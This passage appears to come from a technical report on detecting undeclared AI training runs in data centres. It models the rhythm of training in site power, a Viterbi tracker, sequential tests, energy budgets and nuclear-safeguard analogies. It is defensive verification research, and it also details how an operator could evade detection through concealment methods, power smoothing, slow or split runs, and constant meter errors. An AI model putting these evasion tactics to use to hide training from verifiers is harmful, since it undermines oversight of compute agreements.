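Even with every check in place, the remaining uncertainty is large for a fleet of this size. Its average utilisation from serving is about 0.13, and at that level the tightest version of the bound is 0.042. The fleet could execute 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP a day at its peak rate, so the bound would leave room for about 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP of undeclared work every day. Training in all the spare hours would use 9.1 × 10^23 FLOP, well above that. Training only in the fixed night block would use 4.0 × 10^23 FLOP, which is so close to the bound that a small meter error could hide the difference.

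Nearly all of that remaining room for undeclared work comes from overhead, which rerunning the declared work does not reduce. Kimpson and colleagues estimate that the worst-case bound would fall to 0.030 if the verifier could measure overhead directly through a trusted channel. In the example fleet, that would leave room for about 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP of undeclared work a day, less than a third of what the night block would use.

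## Does the rhythm of training survive in the combined load?

The rhythm of a large synchronous run should survive in the combined load, because the power swings of its accelerators add up while the fluctuations of separate servers largely cancel out. Simulations support this, but nobody has published a test on a fleet that serves users while training. Some operators also smooth their power draw to protect the grid, which can remove the rhythm before it reaches the meter.

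### Why training swings and serving does not

The accelerators in a synchronous run compute and exchange results in step, so their power rises and falls together. Serving has no common step. Wilkins and colleagues note that one server's power can change a lot in less than a second, but a rise on one server often coincides with a fall on another. *Smoothing the Ramp, Not the Peak* (2026) attributes the difference to the mix of short and long prompts that users send.

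Estimates of how far training power swings, and how often, vary widely. Ko and Zhu (2025), in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, modelled data-centre power to study its effect on the grid. In their model, power drops by 30% on average during each exchange, and the cycle repeats 0.5 to 1.5 times per second (0.5 to 1.5 hertz, or Hz).

Other studies assume deeper and often slower swings. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (Krajacic, Pierrou and colleagues, 2026) models a site whose load falls to half its rated level and recovers once a second, and cites reports of falls to a tenth. *EasyRider* (2026) describes clusters that shed most of their load at the end of a training step. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) assumes that H100s fall from full power to idle, which would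 make the load of 100,000 of them swing by 66.7 MW.

| Source | Drop in power | How often it repeats |
|---|---|---|
| Ko and Zhu | 30% | 0.5 to 1.5 times a second |
| Krajacic and colleagues | 50%, with reports of 90% | Once every 20 seconds to once a second |
| *EasyRider* | 80–95% | Every few seconds |
| *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* | 86% of GPU power | Every 1 to 10 seconds |

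Deeper swings make training easier to detect, but slower ones can make it harder if the verifier searches only around one cycle per second. The length of a step depends on the model, the number of tokens in each step and the number of accelerators. Suppose the example fleet's night block of 40,000 accelerators trains a model with 400 billion weights on 16 million tokens per step. At six FLOP per weight for each token, one step takes:

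(6 × 4 × 10^11 × 1.6 × 10^7) / (40,000 × 10^15 × 0.35) ≈ 2.7 seconds

That is a cadence of 0.36 Hz. With half as many accelerators, it would be 0.18 Hz. A mixture-of-experts model like DeepSeek's, which uses only 37 billion weights per token, would finish the same step in a quarter of a second, or about 4 Hz. "About once a second" is therefore a reasonable middle value, though a real run could be several times faster or slower.

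A slow run can still show up at higher frequencies, because abrupt changes in power also produce variation at multiples of the cadence. By the formula Krajacic and colleagues use, if a load spends 80% of each step at high power, the amplitude of its variation at twice the cadence is about 81% of the amplitude at the cadence. A run at 0.18 Hz would then also be visible at 0.36 Hz.

### How the swings add up

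If the power draw of N accelerators swings in step by the same amount, the total swing is N times that of one accelerator. Independent fluctuations partly cancel, so their total grows only with the square root of N. For example, 100 servers that each vary by 1 kW independently vary by about 10 kW together, while 100 that move in step vary by 100 kW.

Suppose training makes up 30% of a site's load and swings by 30%. The other 70% of the load comes from 1,000 serving replicas (separate copies of a model, each on its own accelerators) that each fluctuate by 40%:

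Training: 30% × 30% = 9% of the total load

Serving: 70% × 40% / √1,000 ≈ 0.9% of the total load

Training therefore changes the combined load about ten times as much as serving does, even though the training load is less than half as large. This ratio overstates the difference, because the 9% for training is the full swing from top to bottom, while the 0.9% for serving is a standard deviation. If the high-power phase takes two-thirds of each step, training has a standard deviation of about 4.2%, roughly five times that of serving.

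The difference is even larger near the frequency at which training steps repeat, because training concentrates its fluctuations there while serving spreads them over many frequencies. If serving's fluctuations are spread evenly between 0.1 and 4 Hz, those within a band 0.0625 Hz wide amount to only about 0.11% of the total load. Training would produce about 2.5% in the band around its step frequency, over 20 times as much, even if the length of each step varied by about 10%.

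These figures depend on the serving replicas fluctuating independently. With a correlation of 1% between every pair, the total fluctuation of 1,000 replicas would be 3.3 times as large, or 2.9% of the load. Shared bursts of traffic could cause some correlation. Most bursts probably build over many seconds or minutes, so they would affect the slow changes in the load more than its rhythm at one cycle per second.

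In the example fleet, the night block draws about 40 MW of the 75 MW total if serving uses 0.7 kW per accelerator. A 30% swing in the block's draw would be 12 MW, or 16% of the total. Suppose the 43,000 serving accelerators form about 450 replicas of twelve nodes each, like the one LMSYS tested. If each replica fluctuates by 40%, together they vary by about 0.6 MW. A training run on 2,000 accelerators would swing by the same amount and would be far harder to find than the night block.

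### A simulated data centre

In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson and colleagues tested detection on simulated power readings. They took their simulation of training from Ko and Zhu, who based it on published measurements of GPUs and data centres. In that model, the high-power phase takes 55% to 80% of each step. Fine-tuning jobs cycle more slowly, at 0.3 to 0.7 Hz, and their power drops by 80%.

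Ko and Zhu could not compare their results with detailed measurements from a whole site, because operators keep those private. They found that the results generally resembled public power traces, and researchers from Amazon's cloud division and Meta told them that the results matched their experience. Ko and Zhu called the 90% to 10% split between one dominant run and several small jobs an "educated estimate".

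They left serving out because they expected it to be small, intermittent and on separate low-power equipment. That doesn't describe a fleet that fills its quiet hours with training, so Kimpson and colleagues built their own model of serving power. In it, serving draws on average half of the training run's peak power, with random variation from writing answers, brief pulses from reading prompts and slower variation from mixture-of-experts models.

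Their serving load is very noisy, with writing answers causing fluctuations of about 40% of peak power. They modelled it as one large replica, so its fluctuations don't cancel as they would across thousands of replicas, which probably makes the test harder than it would be with a real fleet. But they haven't compared the serving model with measured power. The simulator that Wilkins and colleagues fitted to real GPU measurements could provide a better model, since it produces four readings a second for each server.

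### Following a rhythm that wanders

The step time of a real training run varies. An overheating GPU or a congested network link can slow every step by tens of percent, for anywhere from tens of seconds to hours. A test for a strong signal at one fixed frequency can then miss the run.

Kimpson and colleagues used a Viterbi tracker, a method from sonar and the search for gravitational waves, to find a rhythm that moves. It works on five minutes of meter readings:

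1. Cut the recording into 36 overlapping pieces of 16 seconds, and measure how strongly the power varies at each of 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz.
2. Divide each result by the median for its piece, and take the natural logarithm. A frequency about seven times as strong as the median scores 2.
3. Find the path through the pieces with the highest total score, choosing one frequency in each piece and subtracting 1 point for every 0.0625 Hz that the path moves.
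4. Divide the total by 36 and compare it with a threshold.

Suppose a rhythm scores 2 at 0.875 Hz, then moves to 0.9375 Hz in the next piece and scores 2 there, while the old frequency scores 0. A path that follows the rhythm gains 2 − 1 = 1 after the deduction for moving, and a path that stays gains nothing, so the best path moves. Random noise also has a best path, but a high score in one piece is rarely followed by another at a nearby frequency. One example with only serving scored 0.73, below the threshold of about 0.91.

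Kimpson and colleagues set the threshold so that about 1% of simulated sites without a large run would exceed it. They tested 200 unconcealed runs at each of several levels of drift. The tracker detected all the runs when the cadence typically strayed by up to 0.4 Hz, and 96% when it strayed by 1.5 Hz. The better of two fixed-frequency tests detected 98% of perfectly steady runs, but only 59% with a drift of 0.1 Hz and 23% with 0.4 Hz.

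The detection rate is impressive, but a 1% false-alarm rate is high for a test that a verifier repeats every five minutes. With 288 periods a day, an honest site would set off about three false alarms daily. A verifier would need to combine results from many periods before accusing anyone. Kimpson and colleagues also set the threshold using only 200 simulated sites, two of which exceeded it, so the true false-alarm rate could easily be somewhat higher or lower than 1%.

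### What the meter has to record

The tracker works well with a meter that takes at least two readings a second and averages each one over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, the detection rate fell to 33%, because the meter can't follow a cycle that also lasts a second. With 20 readings a second, each averaged over a full second, the rate fell to 32%, because the highs and lows of each cycle cancel.

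The fraction of a swing that remains after averaging is:

|sin(π f τ) / (π f τ)|

Here f is the cadence and τ (tau) is the averaging time. For a run at 1 Hz, averaging over a quarter of a second preserves 90% of the swing, averaging over half a second preserves 64%, and averaging over a full second removes the swing entirely.

The simulated meter must take at least two readings a second. It does not filter out fast cycles, so at that rate a cycle faster than 1 Hz appears in the readings at a false, lower frequency, where the tracker can still find it. Many meters filter out such cycles to prevent false readings. A meter with a sharp filter would need about 3.4 readings a second to cover the whole range up to 1.7 Hz.

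Ordinary billing meters are far too slow to show the rhythm. They typically record one total every 15 minutes or more, and a training run whose power cycles at 1 Hz goes through 900 cycles in that time. An operator's own monitoring may also be too slow. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes the system at a Meta data centre, which reads even critical equipment no more than once every three seconds. A verifier would have to install a faster meter, but it could be a modest one that clamps onto the supply cable.

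*Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry* (2026) considers the data that grid operators collect to run their networks. These data usually arrive every few seconds, so they can show only slow rhythms directly. The paper also notes that when a run is split across several sites working on the same training steps, their power follows the same timing. If fast meters at two sites showed matching cadences that drifted in the same way, that would be good evidence that the sites shared a run.

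### Training mixed with other work

Kimpson and colleagues mostly compared a data centre dominated by training with one dominated by serving, whereas a backfilling fleet runs both at once. Two of their other tests come closer to that mix, but neither includes a large serving fleet.

In the first test, the main run's share of peak power fell in stages from 90% to 20%, and the tracker reported training every time. This doesn't show that the tracker could find a run that used only a fifth of a site's power, because small training and fine-tuning jobs took over the rest of the load, and these have rhythms of their own.

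At the 20% setting, the main run has 20% of the peak power, and each of the four small training runs and four fine-tuning jobs has 10%. A 30% drop in the main run changes the total by 6%, while an 80% drop in just one fine-tuning job changes it by 8%. The tracker may therefore have followed one of the smaller jobs. The result shows that training can be detected at a site full of training jobs, but it provides little evidence about whether a serving fleet would hide a run of that size.

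Ko and Zhu made a similar change, reducing the largest run from 90% to 60% of the AI load and giving the rest to more small training and fine-tuning jobs. This weakened the main rhythm, near 1 Hz, but increased variation near 0.5 Hz and 1.8 Hz. A verifier would probably still see periodic work on such a site, but would have more trouble picking out the large run.

The second test is more relevant. Kimpson and colleagues mixed a training run with unrelated work that made up half the metered load. The night block in the example fleet has a similar share, about 53% of the load. Three classifiers, which between them used the tracker's score and other features of the power trace, each identified all 200 examples as training. However, the test used one unspecified load, while training in the fleet would run beside hundreds of serving replicas, whose fluctuations might be partly correlated.

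The number of accelerators in a backfilled run may also change during the night. If an elastic run loses half its accelerators but does the same work in each step, each step takes about twice as long. A cadence of 1 Hz would fall to 0.5 Hz, a change of eight moves of 0.0625 Hz. The tracker would subtract 8 points once, lowering its average over 36 pieces by 0.22. The tracker could probably tolerate one such change in five minutes, but several would make the run much harder to find. Kimpson and colleagues simulated gradual drift, not sudden changes in the size of a run.

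Some kinds of training would not produce the rhythm. Sample generation for reinforcement learning has no common step, so its power draw looks like that of ordinary serving. An asynchronous training run would also be outside the method's scope.

The most useful missing test would add a training run to the combined power of a large serving fleet, then vary the run's share of the load and let accelerators join and leave. The scaling argument gives good reason to expect a run that makes up half the load to be visible, but one that makes up only 2% or 3% might not be.

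### Other loads with a rhythm

To see which other regular loads could pass for training, Kimpson and colleagues gave their three classifiers five simulated loads that did not train a model:

| Simulated load | Share identified as training |
|---|---|
| Training steps whose results the program discards | 100% |
| Steps that calculate weight changes but never apply them | 97–100% |
| A repeating program unrelated to AI | 100% |
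| A power controller that cycles at 0.4 Hz | 100% |
| Serving whose requests arrive in regular bursts | 100% |

A faster meter would not solve this problem if the two loads had the same pattern of power use. The last two rows matter most to an honest operator, since few companies would have reason to run the work in the first two rows at scale.

Batch requests are probably the biggest concern for backfilling, because operators use them to fill the same quiet hours. A bulk job may repeat the same calculations and data transfers on every accelerator it uses, which could give it a cycle like that of training. The same could happen in a group of servers that only processes prompts and always has a queue. The simulation made the whole serving load rise and fall together, but separate batch servers in a real fleet would produce a large swing only if they ran in step, and normally nothing synchronizes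 them. The combined power of batch work spread over thousands of independent servers should therefore vary much less than the table suggests.

The same reasoning applies to power controllers. On a single A100, Kimpson and colleagues measured a cycle of 0.31 to 0.45 Hz that came from the card's power management. The cycles on different cards should be independent, so their combined signal would weaken relative to the training signal as the number of cards grew. A single controller for a whole building's cooling or power equipment could still make training harder to detect.

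A verifier could keep a list of known rhythms at each site and ignore them, as gravitational-wave researchers do with interference from their instruments. The verifier would need access to the site to make the list. It could also miss real training whose rhythm matched a frequency on the list.

Permitted fine-tuning is harder to exclude, because it is training. Small jobs cause little difficulty. Leaving out the eight in the main simulation, each with 1.25% of the peak power, changed the detection rate by at most two percentage points. But a permitted job with 10% of the load could well produce an alarm by itself.

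The verifier could not work out the size of the job from the size of the swing. A 40 MW job whose power drops by 30% and a 15 MW job whose power drops by 80% both swing by 12 MW. The site's total energy use could help to separate them, but Kimpson and colleagues found in their paper on covert compute that energy sets only a loose limit on hidden work.

### Evidence from real sites

All the detection rates come from simulations, but measurements confirm that servers' power draw can rise and fall together during large training jobs. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (2025) shows regular power drops on eight servers at the company Sustainable Metal Cloud while they trained a model with 70 billion weights. Krajacic and colleagues also reproduce recorded load profiles from three patterns of AI training, including regular dips as GPUs wait for one another.

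Choukse, Warrier and colleagues (2025), from Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, report in *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* that power swings in production data grow with the size of the training job. Ardestani and colleagues describe the same effect at Meta, where a single pretraining job on most of a cluster's GPUs causes large swings in the power of the whole data centre. Ko and Zhu cite grid monitoring reports that link AI data centres to oscillations near 1 Hz. If grid monitors can detect the rhythm, a meter at the site's edge should be able to as well.

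However, these are dedicated training jobs, and none of the studies reports how often a detector would find one running beside a serving fleet. Wang and colleagues provide measured traces of both training and serving, and a way to compare how regular they are, but they measured GPUs, not the power supplied to a whole facility.

Smoothing is the strongest reason to doubt that a meter will always detect the training rhythm. Meta tested software that keeps power from falling between bursts of training work. Ardestani and colleagues report that, on a cluster covering a whole region, the software "completely mitigated" the training pulses and reduced performance by less than 3%. Meta built it to protect the grid and its own equipment, so an operator could remove the signal a verifier needs without trying to hide anything.

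Hardware can have the same effect. Nvidia says the power supplies for its GB300 systems store energy to smooth out spikes in demand, and can reduce peak grid demand by up to 30%. A large enough energy store between the accelerators and the meter could flatten the load entirely. A verifier might then need a second meter between the store and the accelerators.

Partial smoothing may leave enough of the training rhythm for the tracker to detect. In the earlier case of a site with 30% training, removing 90% of the swing would leave a swing of 0.9% of the total load. That is no larger than the overall fluctuation from serving, but still about twice as strong as serving in the narrow band around the cadence. In simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, equipment that suppressed half the swing near the cadence reduced detection by at most two percentage points. When it suppressed 90% or more near the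 middle of the range, detection fell to between 45% and 63%.

The pulses are no longer obvious in Meta's recording, but traces of them may remain. Nobody has reported running the tracker on the recording. Kimpson and colleagues plan to test their method on several GPUs with an external meter, but do not yet have the equipment.

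## How do a run's length and total compute change its chance of detection?

A developer can reach a given total compute quickly on many accelerators or slowly on a few. The slow run is harder to detect from a site's energy use, even though the verifier gets more days of readings. But a large run slow enough to go undetected would take years, unless the verifier's predictions have a constant error that more readings can't remove.

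### A small share for a long time

In the example fleet, 8,000 accelerators training around the clock perform about 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP a day and reach 10^25 FLOP in 41 days. With 800 accelerators, the same run takes 413 days.

Suppose the verifier predicts how much energy the site would use each day without training, and the prediction is wrong by a random amount that changes from day to day. Let a be the share that training adds to daily energy, and σ (sigma) the standard deviation of the daily error as a share of the same total. Over n days, training adds up to n × a. The random errors partly cancel, so they add up to only about σ√n. Dividing the first by the second gives the strength of the signal in standard deviations:

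z = n a / (σ √n) = a √n / σ

For a run of fixed size, a longer watch gives a stronger signal. For fixed total compute, however, a longer run has to be smaller. If n × a always equals the same number A, then:

z = A / (σ √n)

A run that takes four times as long therefore produces half the signal.

If each accelerator draws 0.7 kW while serving, the example fleet uses about 1,344 MWh a day without training. An accelerator draws 0.7 kW more in training than when idle, so training on 800 idle accelerators adds 1% to that total. The daily error is assumed to be 3%, equivalent to misjudging the average number of serving accelerators by 4,200 out of 65,000. The table gives how long each run takes to reach three standard deviations, a level that an honest site would exceed by chance in about one test in 740.

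| Energy added by training | Accelerators | Days to three standard deviations | Compute by then (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8,000 | 1 | 2.4 × 10^23 |
| 2% | 1,600 | 20 | 1.0 × 10^24 |
| 1% | 800 | 81 | 2.0 × 10^24 |
| 0.5% | 400 | 324 | 3.9 × 10^24 |

The smaller runs complete more computation before the verifier detects them. The detection times are averages, because chance can raise or lower the measured excess. After 81 days, the verifier would have detected only about half of the runs that add 1%. Detecting 98% of them would take 225 days, by which time each would have used 5.4 × 10^24 FLOP.

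Errors on successive days may not be independent either. A popular new feature that raises demand on Monday will probably raise it on Tuesday too. With a correlation of 0.5 between one day's error and the next, the time needed to detect the 1% run would triple to 243 days.

### How long can a developer wait?

Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, assume that a developer wants to finish training within about 18 months and note that a typical run takes about 100 days. They would count a detection method as successful if it forced violators to take three years or more, because the state of the art would have advanced by then. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) uses a similar limit of two years.

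These limits exist because training methods improve. Seferis and Fist cite estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of about three each year. By the end of a three-year run, a competitor could in principle train an equally capable model with about 4% of the compute.

If all the verifier's errors are random, the most compute a run can use while staying below three standard deviations grows only with the square root of the run's length. In the example fleet, this maximum is 5.1 × 10^24 FLOP over 18 months and 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP over three years. A run of 10^25 FLOP would exceed the threshold over either period. A run of 10^24 FLOP could stay below it by taking more than three weeks.

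### Errors that waiting does not remove

Some errors are the same every day. If the verifier's estimate of an idle accelerator's power is 16 W too low, its prediction for the example fleet will be 1% too low all year. An error of 9 W in the power of a serving accelerator has the same effect. Both errors are small compared with the spread of about 200 W in published figures for idle power.

A verifier that knows its prediction could be 1% too low has to ignore any excess of up to 1%, or it would eventually accuse an honest operator. It then never detects the run on 800 accelerators, which reaches 10^25 FLOP in 413 days. A run that adds 2% takes 81 days to detect instead of 20, because the verifier can count only half of the run's energy as evidence. The run that adds 10% is still detected on the first day.

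The next table gives the largest run that would stay below the verifier's threshold on average, with and without this constant error.

| Length of run | Random error only (FLOP) | With a constant 1% error as well (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 1.2 × 10^24 | 1.9 × 10^24 |
| 100 days | 2.2 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^24 |
| 18 months | 5.1 × 10^24 | 1.8 × 10^25 |
| 3 years | 7.2 × 10^24 | 3.4 × 10^25 |

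The constant error makes a modest difference for a month-long run. Over 18 months, it more than triples the compute that could go unnoticed, because with this error the hidden compute grows almost in proportion to time.

Kimpson and colleagues make the same distinction in their paper on covert compute. They leave random meter noise out of their calculation because it averages away as the verifier watches for longer. Uncertainty about the energy per operation remains, because the operator can choose the same number formats and data every day. Their bound on hidden operations therefore doubles when the period doubles. In the example fleet, the tightest version of the bound leaves room for 3.7 × 10^23 hidden FLOP a day, at which rate a run would reach 10^25 FLOP in 27 days.

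That is much faster than the 413 days above, because the 1% error is an honest mistake by the verifier, while the bound assumes an operator that exploits every uncertainty in the reading.

### Why random chip inspections are different

A slow run gains almost nothing against inspectors who examine randomly chosen chips. Shavit analysed this for the proposed weight-recording firmware. Suppose a run uses a share b of an operator's chips, and inspectors check s chips in each period. If the run uses 1/k as many chips for k times as long, the chance of catching it is:

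1 − (1 − b/k)^(k s)

If a run uses 10% of the chips for a month, inspectors who check 22 chips a month have a 90% chance of choosing at least one from the run. If the run uses 1% for ten months, their chance in any one month falls to about 20%, but over all ten months it is still 89%. Shavit found that training for up to 100 times as long never reduced the chance of detection by as much as 5%. The calculation assumes that every chip used in the run still holds a record of it.

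A chip that was not used for a forbidden run contains no record of one, so a single positive inspection result proves that a forbidden run took place, and the inspectors' chance of detecting it depends almost entirely on how many chip-days it used. Energy monitoring is different because its readings always contain errors, which accumulate for as long as the run lasts.

Total compute still matters, because inspectors can check fewer chips to catch a larger run. Shavit calculated how many chips they would have to check each year to have a 90% chance of catching a run within 30 days of its end. For an operator with 100,000 H100s, the number is about 24,300 for a run the size of GPT-3, 771 for one of about 10^25 FLOP and 60 for one of 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP.

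### Combining five-minute windows

The rhythm of training can give a much faster answer than daily energy. To turn the tracker's scores for five-minute windows into a decision about a whole run, Kimpson and colleagues use a sequential test, which the verifier can stop at any time:

1. Compare the window's score with the scores of 5,000 simulated windows from honest sites. Call the share of honest windows that score at least as high p.
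2. Calculate 1 / (2√p).
3. Multiply the results from all windows so far.
4. Report training if the product exceeds 1,000.

A window with a middling score has a p of 0.5 and multiplies the product by 0.71. A window with a score that only 1% of honest windows reach multiplies it by 5, so five of them in a row raise the product from 1 to 3,125 and set off the alarm after 25 minutes. A window that scores higher than all 5,000 honest windows multiplies the product by about 35, so two of them are enough to set off the alarm.

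At an honest site, the multiplier averages 1, so the product behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. A gambler who starts with $1 and can't borrow has at most a one-in-1,000 chance of ever reaching $1,000, however long the game lasts. The verifier's false-alarm rate is likewise at most one in 1,000, however long the test runs. In simulations of 2,000 honest sites over a day, the test raised three false alarms, or 0.15%.

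### What concealment costs

Kimpson and colleagues tested eight ways an operator might hide the rhythm, at 46 settings in all. The tracker still detected at least 95% of windows at 43 of these settings. The researchers then ran the sequential test on simulated day-long runs that used the two strongest methods, here called A and B. They also trained small language models with A and B and calculated how much more compute each method needed than honest training to reach the same result.

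| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Windows the tracker misses | 55% | 73% |
| Runs the test detects within an hour | 68% | 44% |
| Within six hours | 100% | 75% |
| Within a day | 100% | 87% |
| Extra compute for the same result | 267% | 93% |

With Method A, the test misses more than half of the windows but still catches every run in less time than one night's training, so a high miss rate does little to hide a long run. Method B is a more serious problem, because 26 of the 200 runs that used it escaped for the whole day. For 25 of those, the test's evidence did not grow on average, so waiting longer would not have caught them.

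A better score could recover some of the missed windows. When Kimpson and colleagues added up the evidence from all possible paths of the rhythm, not just the best one, they detected 61% of windows with method A, up from 45%, and 36% with method B, up from 28%. They didn't repeat the day-long test with this score.

On the night block of 40,000 accelerators, method B would increase the compute needed to train a model from 10^25 to 1.93 × 10^25 FLOP, and the time from 26 nights to about 50. The wasted operations also count towards any legal threshold on total compute, so the operator would pass a limit of 10^25 FLOP with only about half as much useful training.

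The extra compute also uses energy, which makes the run easier to detect by other means. To hide a run from the tracker and still match the daily progress of an honest run on 800 accelerators, an operator would need about 1,540 accelerators. If the verifier's errors are all random, the daily energy test would reach three standard deviations in 22 days instead of 81.

These performance penalties come from a model with only 30 million weights, and nobody has measured them for a large one. Tuning the training settings for method B reduced its penalty from 93% to 81%, and a determined operator might reduce it further. In separate H200 measurements cited by Kimpson and colleagues, four other disguises meant to fool a sensor next to the chip reduced training speed by between 28% and 69%. So far, every method that has worked well has also carried a large performance penalty.

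### Small runs and the rhythm

Using a smaller share of the fleet weakens the rhythm more than it weakens the energy signal. The tracker searches the power spectrum, which measures the square of each swing. If an operator halves the size of a run and doubles its length, the swing halves and its strength in the spectrum falls to a quarter. The longer run gives the tracker twice as many windows to combine, which improves the evidence for a faint rhythm by a factor of about 1.4. The evidence from the rhythm therefore falls to 35% of its original level, while the energy signal falls to 71%.

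The night block is far from this limit. Under the previous section's assumptions about serving, its rhythm would be more than 40 times as strong as the serving fluctuations at nearby frequencies. The rhythm of a run on 800 accelerators would be only about as strong as those fluctuations, so the tracker might detect the run in only some windows.

The sequential test also has a weakness with faint rhythms. The multiplier at an honest site averages 1, but most windows reduce the product, and a few large multipliers offset the reductions. Over a long series of honest windows, the product typically shrinks by about 18% per window. A run that scores only slightly better than an honest site will also shrink the product, so the test may never report it.

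Counting the windows that exceed the tracker's threshold can work better in such cases. Suppose a run exceeds it in 2% of windows and an honest site in 1%. The difference reaches three standard deviations after about 890 windows, or just over three days of continuous training. Kimpson and colleagues tried a rule of this kind, but it caught fewer of their runs overall, and it requires the verifier to fix the observation time in advance.

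### Eight hours a night

Kimpson and colleagues simulated continuous training, but a run in the quiet hours might be active for only eight hours a night. Those eight hours contain 96 five-minute windows, and a 20-minute restart takes up four of them. A run that doesn't hide would set off the alarm after only a few of the other 92, and one that uses method A would still be caught on its first night.

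The rest of the day causes more difficulty. Between one night's training and the next, the verifier records 192 windows without any training, which typically reduce the product by a factor of about 10^16. Evidence from an obvious run could make up for this in a little over an hour, but evidence from a hidden run might not do so before morning, and the test would then keep losing what it gathered at night.

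The simplest solution is for the verifier to choose the hours in advance and test only those. If the verifier carries the product over from one night to the next, the false-alarm limit of one in 1,000 applies to the whole series of nights. Three nights then provide as many windows as one continuous day, so method B might escape detection about 13% of the time.

The tracker can detect a run whose cadence changes from night to night, because it searches each five-minute window separately. A change can even help the verifier. In the simulations, each run kept its cadence and background jobs all day, and a run that was hard to detect in the first hour usually stayed hard to detect. An elastic run that used a different number of accelerators each night would give the verifier a new chance each time. If each run had an independent 25% chance of escaping detection each night under method B, only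 1.6% would escape for three nights. Real nights would resemble one another to some extent, so the true figure is probably between 1.6% and 13%.

Where some training is legal, however, a change of cadence does make it harder to link two nights' work to the same run.

### False alarms over months and many sites

With a 1% false-alarm rate per window, an honest site would have a 62% chance of at least one alarm each eight-hour night and about 350 alarms a year.

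The sequential test reduces the chance of a false alarm to one in 1,000 for as long as the verifier keeps multiplying. Many verifiers would prefer to restart the test each evening, because months without hidden training would otherwise push the product so low that a new run would take a long time to detect. But each restart carries its own one-in-1,000 risk, so restarting nightly at 1,000 sites would produce about 365 false alarms a year.

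Raising the alarm level from 1,000 to 365,000 would reduce this to about one a year. It would delay the detection of an obvious run only slightly. If each window multiplies the product by 5, the test needs eight windows instead of five, which takes 15 more minutes. But a well-hidden run that would be detected at the lower level could escape detection at the higher one.

These figures assume that honest windows are independent and resemble the simulated ones. If a cooling system at one site cycles once a second, it will raise the score of every window for months. The counting rule depends on the same assumptions. If an honest site exceeds the tracker's threshold in 2% of windows, a verifier that expects 1% will become more certain every night that the site is training. Kimpson and colleagues therefore recommend setting the threshold from each site's own recordings, made when it is known not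 to be training.

### Lessons from nuclear safeguards

Nuclear inspectors have dealt with a similar trade-off for decades. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries don't divert material from power plants and fuel factories to weapons. An operator might take a large amount at once (abrupt diversion) or a little at a time (protracted diversion). *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes the agency's objective as "the timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material". An AI agreement would likewise need to specify both an amount of compute and a deadline for the verifier to detect its use.

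Inspectors regularly compare the material that should be in a plant with what they measure. The difference, called material unaccounted for, is rarely zero even when nobody has taken any, because every measurement has some error. Markin and Shipley (1982), in *Timely Detection of Materials Loss*, compared several sequential tests for a series of such differences, judging each by how long it took to detect a loss and how often it caught an abrupt one. Burr and Hamada (2014) applied a test based on cumulative sums, which adds up small losses over many measurements.

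Page's test, one of the methods in Markin and Shipley's comparison, would suit a site that trains only at night. It keeps a running total of the evidence but resets it to zero whenever it would become negative, so a quiet day can't cancel the evidence from the following night. However, it produces more false alarms, for the same reason that nightly restarts do.

A verifier must also choose how often to test. *Revisiting Statistical Aspects of Nuclear Material Accounting* compares a single test of the year's total with tests that are updated as each new measurement arrives. For a small training run at constant power, the year's energy total contains all the evidence that the daily readings do. Daily tests help mainly by catching large runs early. To detect both kinds of run, a verifier could use one test for sudden changes and another for slow ones, each with a stricter threshold than it would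 have alone.

A method from nuclear accounting could also reduce the constant error. *A Statistic Sensitive to Deviations from the Zero-Loss Condition* simulated a plant that separates plutonium from used fuel, and detected both abrupt and protracted losses "with rather high probability" if they followed a period without any loss. For a data centre, the verifier would record the site's energy use during a period known to be free of training, then look for changes from that baseline. Both sets of readings contain the constant error, so it cancels when they are compared.

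The clean period has to be long, because it has random errors of its own. With m clean days followed by n days of training, the error in the difference is:

σ √(1/n + 1/m)

For the run that adds 1% in the example fleet, detection would take 104 days of training after a clean year, or 162 days after 162 clean days. With 81 or fewer clean days, the difference would never reach three standard deviations. Within a year, though, the operator could install new chips, change its models or gain many users, and any of these could make the old readings useless. The method also fails if the operator was already training when the readings began.

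A percentage target for accuracy would be too lenient for the largest fleets. In a fleet ten times the size of the example, a constant error of 1% could hide 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP a day, or 10^25 in 41 days. Nuclear safeguards have a similar problem. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion* recalls a 1990 paper by Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who argued that the IAEA could not meet its detection goals at plants handling large amounts of plutonium. At such a plant, a small percentage error can amount to more than enough plutonium for a weapon.

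### Splitting a run across sites

An operator can also divide a run among several sites, which makes it smaller at each one. For energy monitoring, this works much like spreading the run over time. A run that adds 10% to one site's energy use is detectable on the first day. If the operator divides it among ten similar sites, it adds 1% to each, and a verifier that examines each site separately needs 81 days to detect it.

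A verifier that adds up all ten sites' readings needs only about eight days, because the random errors partly cancel between sites. Constant errors may also partly cancel if the verifier overestimates some sites and underestimates others, but not if they share a cause, such as a wrong idle-power figure for a chip that all ten sites use. Even a clear excess across all ten sites doesn't prove that the sites are working on one model.

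Seferis and Fist use the term "compute structuring" for splitting up a run to avoid regulation, after the practice of splitting bank transfers to stay below a reporting limit. They propose that cloud companies record each customer's total operations, speed and data traffic. A regulator would then combine jobs that follow one another, and simultaneous jobs that exchange a lot of data, and investigate if the combined compute or speed exceeded a limit.

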